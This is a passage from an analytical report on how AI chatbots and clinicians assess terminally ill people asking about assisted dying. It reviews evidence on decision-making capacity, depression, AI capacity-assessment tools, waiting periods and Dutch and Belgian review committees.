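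Testers should score three errors separately: missing someone in danger, withholding lawful information from a dying patient, and getting the local law wrong. The test would also have to be large. A detector would have to assess about 1,500 representative conversations with people who aren't dying, without mistaking any of them for dying patients, before testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below the 0.2% in the example.

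If models detect danger equally well whether or not the user mentions a terminal illness, a company could reasonably let them offer dying people more personal help. If a false claim of terminal illness makes them miss a crisis, the company should offer that help only after someone has checked the diagnosis.

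## Judging decision-making capacity in a conversation

A person with a confirmed diagnosis may still be unable to make the decision. A dying patient may be too confused to understand what an assisted death is, or too depressed to believe that anything else could help. Assisted-dying laws therefore generally require decision-making capacity. A company that wanted its model to screen users would have to work out whether a model can judge capacity from a conversation.

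### Four abilities

The usual definition of decision-making capacity comes from Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, who first sketched it in 1988. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025), a review of the tests clinicians use, sets out its four parts. The examples of failure below are invented.

| Ability | What it involves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasping the relevant facts | After two explanations, a woman with dementia still thinks the prescription is a stronger painkiller |
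| Appreciation | Applying the facts to oneself | A depressed man can explain how palliative care helps other people but is certain that nothing could help him |
| Reasoning | Weighing options and consequences consistently | A man wants above all to meet the grandchild due next month, asks to die this week, and can't explain how the two fit together |
| Expressing a choice | Communicating a decision | A delirious woman answers yes, then no, then yes again within an hour |

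Capacity is specific to a decision. A patient might be able to decide when to leave hospital but not whether to stop treatment, and might be better able to make either decision after a night's sleep. Asking whether the woman in Portland "has capacity" therefore makes little sense without naming the decision, and so far she has only decided to ask how a law works.

Doctors also presume that adults have capacity unless there is evidence against it, because if they find that a patient lacks it, someone else makes the decision. The presumption is usually right for healthy people. *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) cites a meta-analysis which found that 2.8% of healthy older adults lacked capacity, compared with 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents. People who qualify for assisted dying are seriously ill, so the figure for healthy adults is a poor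 guide to them.

*Capacity and assisted dying/assisted suicide* (2023), submitted to a parliamentary committee by the British and American researchers of the Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group, also gives a legal reason to doubt the presumption of capacity here. In England, an assessor has to show that a patient lacks capacity, because the assessor may then treat the patient without consent. But nobody could request an assisted death on another person's behalf. The group therefore suggests that legislators might want applicants to prove their own capacity. That rule is reasonable for the final approval, where a mistake could be irreversible, but it would be odd to require the same proof for a conversation about the law.

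### Whether graver choices need a higher standard

All four abilities come in degrees, but the law requires a yes-or-no judgment, so someone has to decide how much ability is enough. Many clinicians require greater ability when the decision has more serious consequences.

Fogal and Schwan illustrate the problem with two imaginary patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are 40, both have moderate paranoia and mania, and both refuse to let surgeons amputate an infected toe, partly because they distrust the medical team. Their decision-making abilities are identical. But Hansel has other illnesses, and another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat sepsis in Gretel.

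It seems right to respect Gretel's refusal, but it is much less clear that anyone should respect Hansel's. Supporters of a sliding standard, such as the philosopher Dan Brock, can explain the difference by saying that Hansel needs greater abilities to count as having capacity because his choice is more dangerous. Under a fixed standard, assessors could not let Gretel keep her toe without also letting Hansel risk his life. Critics such as Mark Wicclair and Carl Elliott object that a sliding standard brings the assessor's view of the outcome into what should be a judgement about the patient's mind.

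Fogal and Schwan would also treat the two patients differently, but they don't think Hansel's decision is any less his own than Gretel's. A doctor who overrules him is being paternalistic, perhaps justifiably, and should admit it instead of recording that he lacks capacity. They would replace the yes-or-no finding with a graded measure of autonomy, which doctors would openly weigh against the likely harm. They have not built that measure yet, and a law that has to accept or reject applicants would still need a cut-off.

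Assisted dying makes the dispute harder to settle because people disagree about what the risk is. The Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group points out that someone who sees a request to die as unusual and risky will want a rigorous assessment, while someone who sees it as a reasonable response to suffering will accept a lighter one. Two assessors could therefore observe the same abilities and reach opposite conclusions.

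If an AI company told its model to check a user's capacity before helping with farewell letters, the level of ability required would also depend on how dangerous the company thought such help was. The company would do better to state that judgement openly in its guidelines than to have a model imply to a dying woman that she can't think for herself.

### How well clinicians judge it

Clinicians sometimes disagree even when they watch the same interview. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson et al., 1997), five experienced physicians watched videotaped interviews with 45 older people, 29 of whom had mild Alzheimer's disease, and judged whether each person could consent to treatment. According to *Performing capacity evaluations*, a guide for psychiatrists, the physicians agreed no more often than expected by chance.

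This was a hard test, since people with mild dementia are often close to the borderline. In a later study of 40 patients, clinicians' average agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. On average, the patients they disagreed about fell between those who clearly had capacity and those who clearly lacked it in how cognitively intact they were. Clinicians seem fairly reliable on clear cases and much less reliable on borderline ones, where an assessment matters most.

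Psychiatrists have doubted their own ability to assess requests for assisted dying. Linda Ganzini and colleagues surveyed all 418 psychiatrists in Oregon, and 321 replied. *Attitudes of Oregon psychiatrists toward physician-assisted suicide* (1996) reported that only 6% were very confident they could tell, in a single evaluation, whether a psychiatric disorder was impairing a patient's judgement. Another 43% were somewhat confident and 51% were not at all confident, according to *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide*. Psychiatrists' views on legalisation also affected whether they would agree to do the evaluation. They answered before Oregon's law took effect, so they were predicting how well they would do a task they hadn't tried.

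Kupsch and colleagues found 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment, but none that clinicians could use for assisted-dying requests without limitations or changes. Most assume that the patient is choosing between treatments. There is also no accepted correct answer to check an instrument against, so developers often compare its results with the expert opinion it was supposed to improve on.

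Records of real capacity assessments often lack detail. Doernberg, Peteet and Kim (2016) examined how Dutch doctors evaluated capacity in psychiatric patients who requested assisted dying. According to the Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group, to which Kim belongs, the record in over half of the cases contained only a general statement that the patient had capacity, with no reference to specific abilities. Such a record gives a reviewer nothing to check, though the assessment itself may have been careful.

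### Depression among Oregon's patients

Oregon relies on doctors to notice when depression may be impairing a patient's judgement. *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying* (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, 2008) tested how well this works. A psychologist visited 58 Oregonians who had asked a doctor for assisted dying or contacted an organisation that helps people obtain it. She gave them a questionnaire and a structured interview, and a psychiatrist reviewed recordings of the interviews without knowing which patients had asked to die.

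Fifteen of the 58 participants met the criteria for depression. Eighteen participants later received prescriptions, including three of those fifteen. All three took the medication and died within two months of the interview. No mental health professional had evaluated any of them before the study.

Three out of 18 is one in six, but with so few patients the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. Only 28% of the eligible people invited through the organisation took part, and they may not have been typical. Still, if the rate has stayed in that range, more than 20 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025 were depressed. The Oregon Health Authority recorded two referrals for psychiatric evaluation that year, four in 2024 and 83 since 1998. Doctors used to refer patients much more often, in an average of 28% of cases in the first three years, according to a study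 summarised by the news site BioEdge. Oregon Right to Life, which opposes the law, calls the current number "deeply concerning".

The low count may partly reflect earlier screening. Ganzini and colleagues cite a survey in which Oregon doctors judged that 20% of 143 patients who had requested assisted dying were depressed. None of those patients received a prescription, and the state's count of referrals would leave such people out. But doctors could report only the depression they had noticed. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a 2006 review for British doctors, cites research in which cancer specialists recognised just 13% of severe depression cases among their patients.

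Defenders of the law can also point out that depression doesn't by itself remove capacity, so all three depressed patients may have qualified. Two said depression had played no part in their decision, and the third said it had somewhat influenced hers. She accepted treatment after the interview, and a psychiatrist recorded that her depression had gone into remission before she took the lethal medication. Her wish evidently outlasted her depression, although she had received the prescription while still depressed.

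Many specialists would be stricter. In a survey of 290 US forensic psychiatrists, also cited by Ganzini and colleagues, 58% thought major depression should automatically make a patient incompetent to obtain assisted dying. Ganzini and colleagues want assessors to give most weight to whether a patient has a relevant disorder, because a diagnosis is easier to establish than its effect on a decision. That would make assessments more consistent, but assessors would partly be judging which illnesses a patient has instead of what she can do. They also propose screening every applicant with a short questionnaire and looking more closely at those who score high, which is more modest and has fewer drawbacks.

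Participants in the study also rated their desire to die from 0 (wanting to live as long as possible) to 10 (strongly wanting to die soon). Among those who died during the study, people who had received prescriptions averaged 1.5, compared with 4.7 for the others. A model that treated intense statements about wanting to die as evidence of a settled decision would probably identify the wrong people.

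### An avatar that certifies capacity

Philip Nitschke, an Australian physician, campaigns for the right of any adult with decision-making capacity to end their life, whether or not they are ill. He wants software to replace psychiatrists in assessing capacity. Farrant described the plan in January 2026 in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide*. A person would talk to an AI avatar, which would decide whether they had capacity. If they passed, they would have 24 hours to end their life before they had to retake the test. Early versions of the software were running, but nobody had independently validated them. Nitschke hoped to use them alongside psychiatric reviews for the time being.

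Nitschke argues that doctors are inconsistent gatekeepers. By his account, "the same patient, seeing three different psychiatrists, gets four different answers". He also thinks psychiatrists let their preconceptions affect their assessments.

The evidence on clinicians supports some of this, but not his conclusion. A model could consistently make the same mistake. Disagreement between clinicians is also useful because it shows that a case is borderline and needs more attention. A single avatar would give the same patient a clear yes, and nobody would know that the case had been difficult.

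Nitschke couldn't find a psychiatrist who thought the avatar was a good idea. Critics worry that it could mistake emotional distress for informed consent. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, argued in 2021 that the software's reasoning would be opaque and could entrench existing biases. Nitschke accepts that bias is a risk and promises to reduce it as far as possible.

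The 24-hour limit has some merit because capacity can change, and a patient in Oregon may take the medication months after anyone last checked. But someone in a suicidal crisis could remain lucid for the whole 24 hours. Capacity is also only one of the conditions in assisted-dying laws, and passing this test would not show that the person was ill, knew about the alternatives or was free from pressure.

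*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) proposes a smaller role for AI, which could help doctors decide which patients need a full assessment and alert them to their own biases. The paper argues that an AI tool wouldn't have to be very accurate to be useful, because clinicians find the task so difficult. It also warns that a model could learn the biases in past assessments, that patients might not want AI involved, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for a mistake.

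### Tests of language models

The closest recent test concerns guardianship. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet written summaries of 234 cases that Turkish courts had sent to a hospital board of three specialists. They asked each model to choose one of four kinds of legal protection or none.

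Gemini matched the board most often, in 86.3% of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched it in 65.8%. The models repeated 94–97% of their answers about a month later. But they matched the board in only about 30% of the 27 cases in which it had recommended a voluntary form of guardianship, for people who can't manage their affairs because of old age, disability or serious illness. In those cases, the models often recommended full guardianship instead. The summaries didn't mention whether the person had asked for a guardian, which the voluntary form requires, so missing information probably explains part of the failure.

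The models were as consistent as Nitschke wants, but they made a systematic error about some of the people who most resemble his likely users. The results are also weak evidence of how a model would judge capacity in a conversation, because doctors had already examined the patients and the summaries included findings such as poor insight or difficulty following the interview. The models had to match those findings to a legal category, whereas a chatbot would have to make the findings itself.

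In a small follow-up, two specialists revised 13.3% of their initial recommendations when they worked alone and 6.7% when they could see a model's answer. Aydogan and colleagues tentatively interpret the lower rate as greater consistency. It could also mean the specialists stopped questioning themselves once a model had agreed with them.

Models may not be consistent on less structured judgements. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts on how much support people with neurodevelopmental disorders need. The models described themselves as much more intellectually humble than the experts described themselves, but humility was unrelated to how consistent the decisions were. A model's modest tone is therefore no reason to place more trust in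 its judgement of capacity.

### What text can and cannot show

Understanding is the easiest of the four abilities to check in text. A model can explain Oregon's procedure to the woman in Portland and ask her to describe it in her own words. If she thinks she would have to leave hospice to apply, her answer will show it, and the model can correct her. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because she could have copied it or a relative could have typed it.

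Appreciation is much harder to judge, because doing so requires facts about the person's situation. "Nothing else can help me" may be an accurate report of what the person's oncologist said, or it may be a symptom of depression. The 2006 review warns that depressed patients with a terminal illness may dismiss palliative care and any possibility of relief, so their choice can look more obvious than it is.

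Text can show whether someone's reasoning is coherent, but coherence isn't enough to establish capacity. The same review describes suicidal people who calmly make a convincing case for dying. Knowing a person makes it easier to judge whether their reasons fit their values. Doctors in England and Wales whom Annabel Price interviewed for a doctoral thesis considered knowing the patient a core condition of assessing capacity. Many of Oregon's prescribers have had little chance to get to know their patients, since the median doctor–patient relationship among people who died under the law in 2025 had lasted four weeks.

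A chatbot with a year of saved conversations might have more evidence of a user's values than that doctor does, which is probably the biggest advantage it could have. But if the user worked out her reasons with the chatbot's help, it could mistake its own suggestions for her long-held values.

A choice is easy to express in text, and saved conversations can show whether it has changed. But slow or very short replies, like those of the man with motor neurone disease, don't show that someone can't decide. English law treats people as unable to make a decision if they can't communicate it by any means, as can happen in the most severe cases of locked-in syndrome. The Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group calls this a workaround, because nobody can find out whether such people are able to decide. That reason doesn't apply to people who type slowly, so it wouldn't justify software judging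 them unable to decide.

Pressure from other people needs a separate check, because a woman can have all four abilities and still be doing what her son wants. The law in England recognises incapacity only when an impairment of the mind or brain causes it, so she could be unable to weigh her options because of that pressure and still count as having capacity. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes the warning signs clinicians look for, including isolation, dependency, emotional manipulation and financial loss. A user might mention some of these, but asking her about her son could put her at risk if he is reading the screen.

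A chatbot can still use the four abilities as a guide to helping people without judging their capacity. It could offer to check the woman's understanding of the procedure, ask what she has heard about pain relief, and suggest that she tell her doctor if her mood has been low.

### A study that could validate an AI assessor

To have a model certify capacity for assisted dying, researchers would first need a suitable test, since Kupsch and colleagues found none. They would then need volunteers who were seriously considering assisted dying where it is legal, including people with depression, early dementia and conditions that make communication difficult. Several clinicians would interview each volunteer in person, with access to medical records, and rate the four abilities separately before comparing notes. If the clinicians disagreed, the researchers should record the case as uncertain.

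The model would interview the same people by text, without seeing the clinicians' ratings, and repeat the interviews a week later to test its consistency. Other clinicians would rate capacity from the transcripts alone, to show how much the text leaves out. The study should also include actors coached to pass and actors playing people under pressure from a relative.

The most important error would be certifying someone who lacks capacity, and measuring how often a model makes it would take many people. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, researchers would have to test the model on about 60 people who lack capacity and see no errors. Assuming one volunteer in ten lacks capacity, they would need about 600 volunteers. At the 28% participation rate in Ganzini's study, that means inviting more than 2,000 people, over three times as many as received prescriptions in Oregon in 2025.

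An error rate of 5% might be acceptable for a tool that helps doctors decide whom to examine more closely, but it would be far too high for Nitschke's avatar, because nobody would catch its mistakes. To show that the avatar's error rate was below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 30,000 volunteers, more than the number of people who requested assisted dying in Canada in 2024.

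## Waiting periods and changes of mind

Waiting periods exist because someone can have full decision-making capacity when she asks to die and still feel differently two weeks later. A single interview can't show whether a wish will last, so Oregon requires patients to ask again after at least 15 days.

A wait can also show whether treatment changes a patient's wish to die, but only if somebody treats the patient in the meantime. Doctors can sometimes bring pain under control within days. Antidepressants usually take several weeks to work, so a depressed patient could repeat her request after 15 days and still be just as depressed. The 90 days on Canada's Track 2 allow more time to try a treatment.

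Even a lasting wish to die may come from depression. Quill (2003), in *Professional Organizations’ Position Statements on PAS*, notes that thoughts of ending one's life are common among terminally ill people and may fluctuate. But about half of the patients whose desire for assisted dying persists also show some evidence of clinical depression. Their wish could outlast a waiting period because nobody had treated the depression.

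### How often dying people change their minds

For *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2000), Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel interviewed 988 Americans whose doctors expected them to live six months or less. About 11% had seriously considered an assisted death for themselves. The researchers interviewed the survivors again two to six months later.

Of the 71 survivors who had considered assisted dying at first, 36 no longer did, and 29 others had started to. The total therefore fell only slightly, from 71 to 64, although half of the original group had changed their minds.

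People who had newly begun to consider an assisted death had odds of depressive symptoms about five times as high, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 23. They were also more often short of breath. Emanuel and colleagues concluded that doctors shouldn't treat a request as a settled view, and called Oregon's waiting period an important safeguard.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The study linked depression to starting to consider an assisted death, which doesn't show that treating depression makes the wish go away. Considering an assisted death is also different from asking for one. Among the patients who died during the study, caregivers knew of only four who had raised the subject with a doctor. People who make a formal request seem to be more settled, since only about 3% of Canada's requests in 2024 were withdrawn.

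The study does allow a rough estimate of how many changes of mind a wait would catch. The second interview came 125 days after the first on average, and 35 of the 71 were still interested. If people lose interest at a steady rate, the share still interested after *t* days is

(35/71)^(*t*/125)

On that assumption, 1% would have changed their minds after two days, 8% after 15 days and 40% after 90.

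The weak point is the assumption of a steady rate. If a patient's wish swings from day to day, the chance that she is having a better day after 48 hours could be much higher than 1%. But her second request could also fall on another bad day, and then even a 15-day wait would not reveal that her wish varies.

### What the wait costs

The woman in Portland has about four months to live, so a 15-day wait would take up an eighth of her remaining time. Many patients have less time. Compassion & Choices cites a study of nursing home residents with a prognosis of under six months, in which those who died had lived a median of 1.84 months. Fifteen days is more than a quarter of that.

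California's law originally required 15 days between oral requests, and some patients died during the wait. Others became too weak or disoriented to sign a final form confirming their intention, according to KFF Health News' *Asking Never Hurts*.

The most quoted figures come from the health system Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which studied its patients in the law's first year. Compassion & Choices' *Participation in California End of Life Option Act Dips Slightly* reports that a third of those who asked for assisted dying died before completing the process, "including 21 percent during the 15-day waiting period". That could mean 21% of everyone who asked, or 21% of the third who died, which would be only 7% of everyone who asked. Kaiser had staff to guide patients through the process, so a larger share of patients elsewhere may have died before completing it.

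Based on the earlier estimate, about 8 in every hundred people would change their minds during a 15-day wait, and between 7 and 21 would die during it. These numbers don't settle whether the wait is worth having. An assisted death that someone would have decided against a week later is irreversible, and people disagree about how much worse it is than a natural death for someone who wanted an assisted one. Some of those who died waiting would also have changed their minds or never taken the medication.

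Patients often wait longer than the legal minimum. According to Compassion & Choices, Hawaii's health department reported in 2021 that 49 patients had died while trying to use the state's law, after waiting an average of 41 days. The law required only 20. The extra time presumably went on things like finding willing doctors and getting appointments, which a shorter waiting period wouldn't fix.

### How legislators shortened the waits

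Legislators have mostly responded to these deaths by shortening the wait or making it easier to waive. Compassion & Choices lists the US changes below. *Same-day assisted suicide in Canada, report reveals*, by Right To Life UK, which opposes assisted dying, mentions the Canadian 10-day rule.

| Place | Year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 2020 | Doctors can waive the wait for patients likely to die during it |
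| Canada | 2021 | 10 days removed for Track 1; 90 days set for the new Track 2 |
| California | 2022 | 15 days cut to 48 hours |
| Hawaii | 2023 | 20 days cut to 5, with a waiver |
| Washington | 2023 | 15 days cut to 7 |
| Colorado | 2024 | 15 days cut to 7, with a waiver |
| Maine | 2025 | Doctors can waive up to 10 of the 15 days |

Canada's two changes follow the same principle, even though they look contradictory. People with longer to live should wait longer, because waiting takes up a smaller part of their remaining lives and they would lose more if they died by mistake.

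Many patients have used the shorter waiting periods. Of the 1,798 Californians who began the process and got a prescription in 2025, 1,434 waited less than 15 days between requests. The California Department of Public Health's *End of Life Option Act Report 2025* (2026) gives this as 82.5%, but its own counts work out to 80%. Prescriptions in California rose by 47% in the first year of the shorter wait. That fits the claim that the old rule had shut people out, but we can't tell from it how many of the extra patients would have changed their minds by day 15.

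### Same-day and next-day deaths in Ontario

Canada has no minimum wait on Track 1, so a person can ask for an assisted death and die the same day. According to Right To Life UK, 65 people in Ontario did so in 2023, and another 154 died the day after asking. The province's MAID Death Review Committee, which has 16 members from medicine, law, ethics and other fields, examined some of these deaths.

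One case involved Mrs B, a woman in her 80s who had complications after heart surgery. She asked about assisted dying, then told the assessor she wanted to withdraw, citing her personal and religious values, and preferred palliative care. The next day her husband, who was exhausted from caring for her, took her to an emergency department, which sent her home. After she was refused a hospice place, he asked for an urgent assessment. A second assessor found her eligible. The first questioned the urgency and the sudden change and asked to see her again, but the second thought the case was too urgent to wait. A third clinician was brought in that evening, and Mrs B died that night. This account comes from the committee member Ramona Coelho (2025), a family doctor and critic of Canada's system.

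Zeale's *Physician warns patients being rushed to euthanasia through MAiD program* reports that most of the committee thought her case had received too little time and evaluation. Even a compulsory one-day wait would have let the first assessor return and ask her what had changed, though it would not have found her a hospice place.

Mr C's case shows why clinicians hurry. He was in his seventies, had metastatic cancer, and asked for an assessment five days after entering palliative care. Before the assessment, his condition worsened and he could no longer communicate. The palliative care team told the clinician that he had lost capacity. The clinician "vigorously roused" him and accepted a mouthed "yes", according to Lemmens (2025), in *What Ontario MAID Death Review Committee Reports Tell Us*. Lemmens, a law professor who sits on the committee, considers the case extreme.

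A fixed waiting period would have prevented Mr C's assisted death, and that would probably have been right, given the doubts about his capacity. It would also have stopped someone who had wanted an assisted death for a year but formally asked only in the last week.

We can't tell from these cases how common such problems are, because the committee reviews deaths chosen to illustrate particular issues. The Office of the Chief Coroner's *MAiD Death Review Committee Report 2024* (2024) notes that only a small number of Ontario's assisted deaths have raised concerns. The committee also doesn't seek consensus or count votes, as Catholic Conscience's *MDRC 2024-4* explains, so its reports are no more precise than "most" about how many members held a view. Even Live Action, which opposes assisted dying, quotes members' view that same-day and next-day deaths are "not inherently problematic". Coelho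 is more worried, partly because these deaths occur most often in Western Ontario, which might reflect local clinicians' habits more than patients' wishes. It could also reflect how quickly clinicians there can reach a dying patient.

### What a model can learn about a lasting wish

Oregon's doctors hear a request at least twice. A model may receive it only once, in a ten-minute conversation, and without memory it would treat the same question three weeks later as new. Its only evidence that a wish is settled is the user's claim.

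The simplest substitute is to ask how long she has felt this way. Her answer may be unreliable, because someone in a very bad week can feel that she has always wanted to die. As with any screening question, people could also learn which answer gets the response they want, so the question is more useful for understanding her than for deciding what to tell her. Asking whether the feeling comes and goes, and what is different on the better days, might reveal that the wish is strongest when she can't breathe or hasn't slept, and her hospice nurse may be able to help with both.

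Memory across conversations seems closer to a real waiting period, but it covers only the days when a patient uses the chatbot. Suppose a patient wants to die on six nights in a month and opens the chatbot only on those nights. The record would show a wish to die in all six conversations, although she wanted to live on the other 24 days. A scheduled appointment is less prone to this error because it can fall on a good day.

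The chatbot should also get her consent before storing what she says, and let her see what it has stored. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to alert the model to danger. A chatbot could instead offer to save a short, dated note in her own words, which she could correct or delete. Three weeks later, it could ask whether anything had changed. It should ask neutrally, since reminding someone that she wanted to die could make her feel she has to stay consistent. A relative who shares her tablet could also see the note, so the chatbot should make it easy to decline.

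No company appears to have tested whether such notes help people notice that their wishes have changed. A trial could compare the notes with a diary that prompts patients at random times. This comparison would also show how badly the chatbot's record was skewed towards bad days.

The best substitute is probably a later conversation with a clinician, who can treat the pain or depression and then see whether the wish remains. The model can help her prepare by listing what has been worst, what has helped and what she wants to ask. It should also tell her when the legal waiting period starts. In California, it starts when a patient makes the request to a physician, even if that physician doesn't take part, according to Kaiser Permanente's *California End of Life Option Act*. Oregon's 15 days also run from the first oral request. The woman in Portland might not know that three weeks of discussing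 it with a chatbot would not count toward the waiting period.

### Slowing a decision without delaying an answer

Waiting periods delay the prescription but not the explanation of the law, so a company would not be copying them if it had its model decline to explain the law until the user came back a few days later. California's 2021 reform cut the wait to 48 hours and, according to Compassion & Choices, also ensured that patients get factual information about the law when they ask.

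Delaying the answer would also do little to slow the decision, because the woman could look up the procedure or ask another chatbot. The first chatbot would then miss the chance to mention pain control or suggest that she talk to her hospice team. If she took the delay as a final refusal, she might lose some of the little time she has left.

The model can slow things down within its answer by explaining the steps, pointing out that the person asking can stop at any of them, and asking what they would want to try first. For someone in a suicidal crisis, time itself is protective, which is another reason to keep the conversation going while urging immediate help.

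Delay makes more sense for riskier help, such as choosing a date or writing farewell letters. A model could suggest starting a letter tonight and returning to it tomorrow, which would be only a small inconvenience for most people. But a hospice patient who may be unable to write by the weekend needs the help now. Oregon allows its waiting period to be waived for much the same reason, but a doctor has to attest that the patient is likely to die before the wait ends. A model would have to rely on what the user says.

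## Second opinions and review after a death

A doctor who waives a waiting period relies on her own estimate of how long the patient has left. She could be wrong about that estimate, the patient's capacity, or whose idea the request was. Most assisted-dying laws therefore require a second clinician to examine the patient before the death, and some also require a committee to examine the records afterwards. The Netherlands has done both for more than twenty years and publishes an unusual amount about the results. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a systematic review, cites a study that found only 16 of 27 jurisdictions with legal assisted dying regularly publish reports, most of them with little detail.

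### The Dutch consultation service

Before granting a request, a Dutch doctor must consult an independent doctor, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion. The opinion covers whether the request is voluntary and well considered, whether the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, whether the patient understands her situation, and whether a reasonable alternative remains.

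The consultant nearly always comes from SCEN (Support and Consultation on Euthanasia in the Netherlands), a national programme that trains doctors for the role. Most of these doctors are general practitioners and some are psychiatrists, according to *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016).

In Oregon, the consulting physician must confirm that the patient qualifies. Dutch law only requires the doctor to get a second opinion, so the doctor can go ahead even if that opinion is negative, knowing that a review committee will read it.

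The review committees also want the consultant to speak with the patient alone for at least part of the visit. A patient may find it hard to admit doubts in front of the doctor who has agreed to help her. In 2025 the committees found that one doctor had broken the rules by attending the consultation.

### What a review committee checks

After an assisted death, the doctor reports it to the municipal coroner instead of certifying a natural death, as *Euthanasia in the Netherlands* (2017) explains. Failing to report is a crime even if the doctor met every other requirement, according to *The legal relevance of a minor patient’s wish to die*. The coroner forwards a file with the doctor's report, the consultant's report and parts of the medical record. At one of five regional committees, a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor then assess the file.

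The Dutch euthanasia review committees handled 10,341 reports in 2025, according to Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*. Assisted deaths made up 6% of all Dutch deaths that year, according to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year* (2026). A legally trained secretary sorts the files first, and in 2025 judged that 95% raised no questions. Committee members assess those online without meeting. They discuss the rest in person, including every case based partly on a psychiatric disorder and every case involving a minor. The committees asked doctors for a written explanation in 18 cases, invited them to explain in person in 23, and found seven breaches.

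With 54 members and three people on each case, the average member assessed about 575 files in the year, which is manageable only because most files are routine.

The committees apply two standards. They check whether the doctor in fact informed the patient, consulted an independent colleague and carried out the assisted death properly. They then ask whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced that the requirements on the request, the suffering and the alternatives were met. A committee can therefore approve a death even if its own members would have judged the patient differently.

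The files also come mainly from doctors who took part, so they would probably not show that a patient was under pressure from her son if she told nobody. The committees see only requests that doctors granted, so they never review the case of a patient whose doctor wrongly turned her away. The committees acknowledge in their report that refusals may be more common.

### Disagreement in psychiatric cases

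Kim and colleagues read the committees' published summaries of 66 assisted deaths of people with psychiatric disorders, from 2011 to 2014. In 16 cases (24%), the doctors involved disagreed. In 13 they disagreed about whether any reasonable treatment remained, and in eight about the patient's competence; some cases involved both. Most of the 16 deaths went ahead with the disagreement unresolved.

In eight cases, a consulting psychiatrist thought the patient didn't meet the criteria, while a consultant from primary care thought the patient did. In seven of the eight, the doctor who provided the assisted death was also a psychiatrist, so most of these were not cases of general practitioners ignoring specialists.

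In seven of the 66 cases (11%), no independent psychiatrist gave an opinion. The committees' published assessments addressed the missing opinion in three of those seven cases, and addressed the disagreement in only two of the 16 cases where doctors disagreed. About two-thirds of the assessments contained nothing specific to the case.

Doctors reported 110 psychiatric cases in those years, and the committees found a breach in one. The patient was a woman in her 80s with chronic depression. Her doctor worked for a mobile clinic that takes patients whose own doctors have refused. The doctor first met her three weeks before her death and saw her twice, both times with relatives present. The doctor wasn't a psychiatrist and didn't consult one, but "had not a single doubt" about the prognosis. The SCEN consultant, a general practitioner, agreed that the case met every criterion.

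These findings show that consultants don't simply approve whatever a colleague sends them. They are weaker evidence about the committees, because members may have discussed a disagreement at length and left it out of a short public summary. Kim and colleagues conclude that the committees generally defer to the doctors, and that it is still unclear whether this is enough oversight.

Dutch practice has also become stricter. *Case report*, an article about organ donation after assisted dying, notes that an opinion from a suitably qualified psychiatrist is now mandatory in psychiatric cases. One of the seven breaches in 2025 involved a doctor who hadn't obtained an independent psychiatrist's opinion. A decade earlier, the committees had let the same omission pass in at least six of the seven cases that Kim and colleagues found.

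### What the committees catch

Miller and Kim (2017), in *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide not meeting due care criteria in the Netherlands*, examined 32 cases from 2012 to 2016 in which the committees had found a breach. In 22, the doctor had broken only procedural rules, about the consultation or how to carry out the death. The other ten involved the criteria for who qualifies, most often whether a reasonable alternative remained. Even in those cases, the committees focused more on whether the doctor had been thorough and professional than on whether the patient should have had an assisted death. The trained consultants had tended to agree with the doctors in these cases.

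The seven breaches in 2025 were also procedural. Five concerned how doctors carried out the death, one concerned the doctor's presence at the consultation, and one concerned the missing psychiatrist. The standards the committees apply would lead one to expect roughly this pattern. Committees can tell from a file whether a psychiatrist saw the patient, but not easily whether her suffering was unbearable.

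Review can also reveal mistakes that many doctors make, since no single doctor sees enough cases to notice the pattern. The Dutch committees noticed that some doctors didn't know what to do when the procedure didn't go as planned. They set a clearer standard from July 2025, and the medical guideline followed later that year.

Review after a death doesn't work if reviewers judge their own cases. In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered the death of Godelieva De Troyer, who had suffered from depression for about 40 years. The doctor who ended her life at her request in 2012 also co-chaired the federal commission that reviewed her death. The commission worked from anonymous forms, and a member who recognised their own case was expected only to keep silent. The court held that Belgium had violated the procedural part of the right to life, because this system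 didn't guarantee an independent review and a later criminal investigation had taken too long. It found no violation in the assisted-dying law itself or in how the doctors had handled her request.

The commission presumably used anonymous forms to keep its members impartial. But a member who withdrew from a case would have revealed whose case it was, so the anonymity made it harder to withdraw.

### Deaths that nobody reports

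Committees can review only the deaths they know about, and doctors don't report every case. Smets, Bilsen and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting of euthanasia in medical practice in Flanders, Belgium*, surveyed doctors about a sample of deaths in 2007 and estimated that they had reported only 53% of assisted deaths to the commission. In the Netherlands, doctors reported 81% of cases in 2015, according to *Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide in Patients With Multiple Geriatric Syndromes*. If that rate still held in 2025, around 2,400 Dutch cases would have gone unreported that year.

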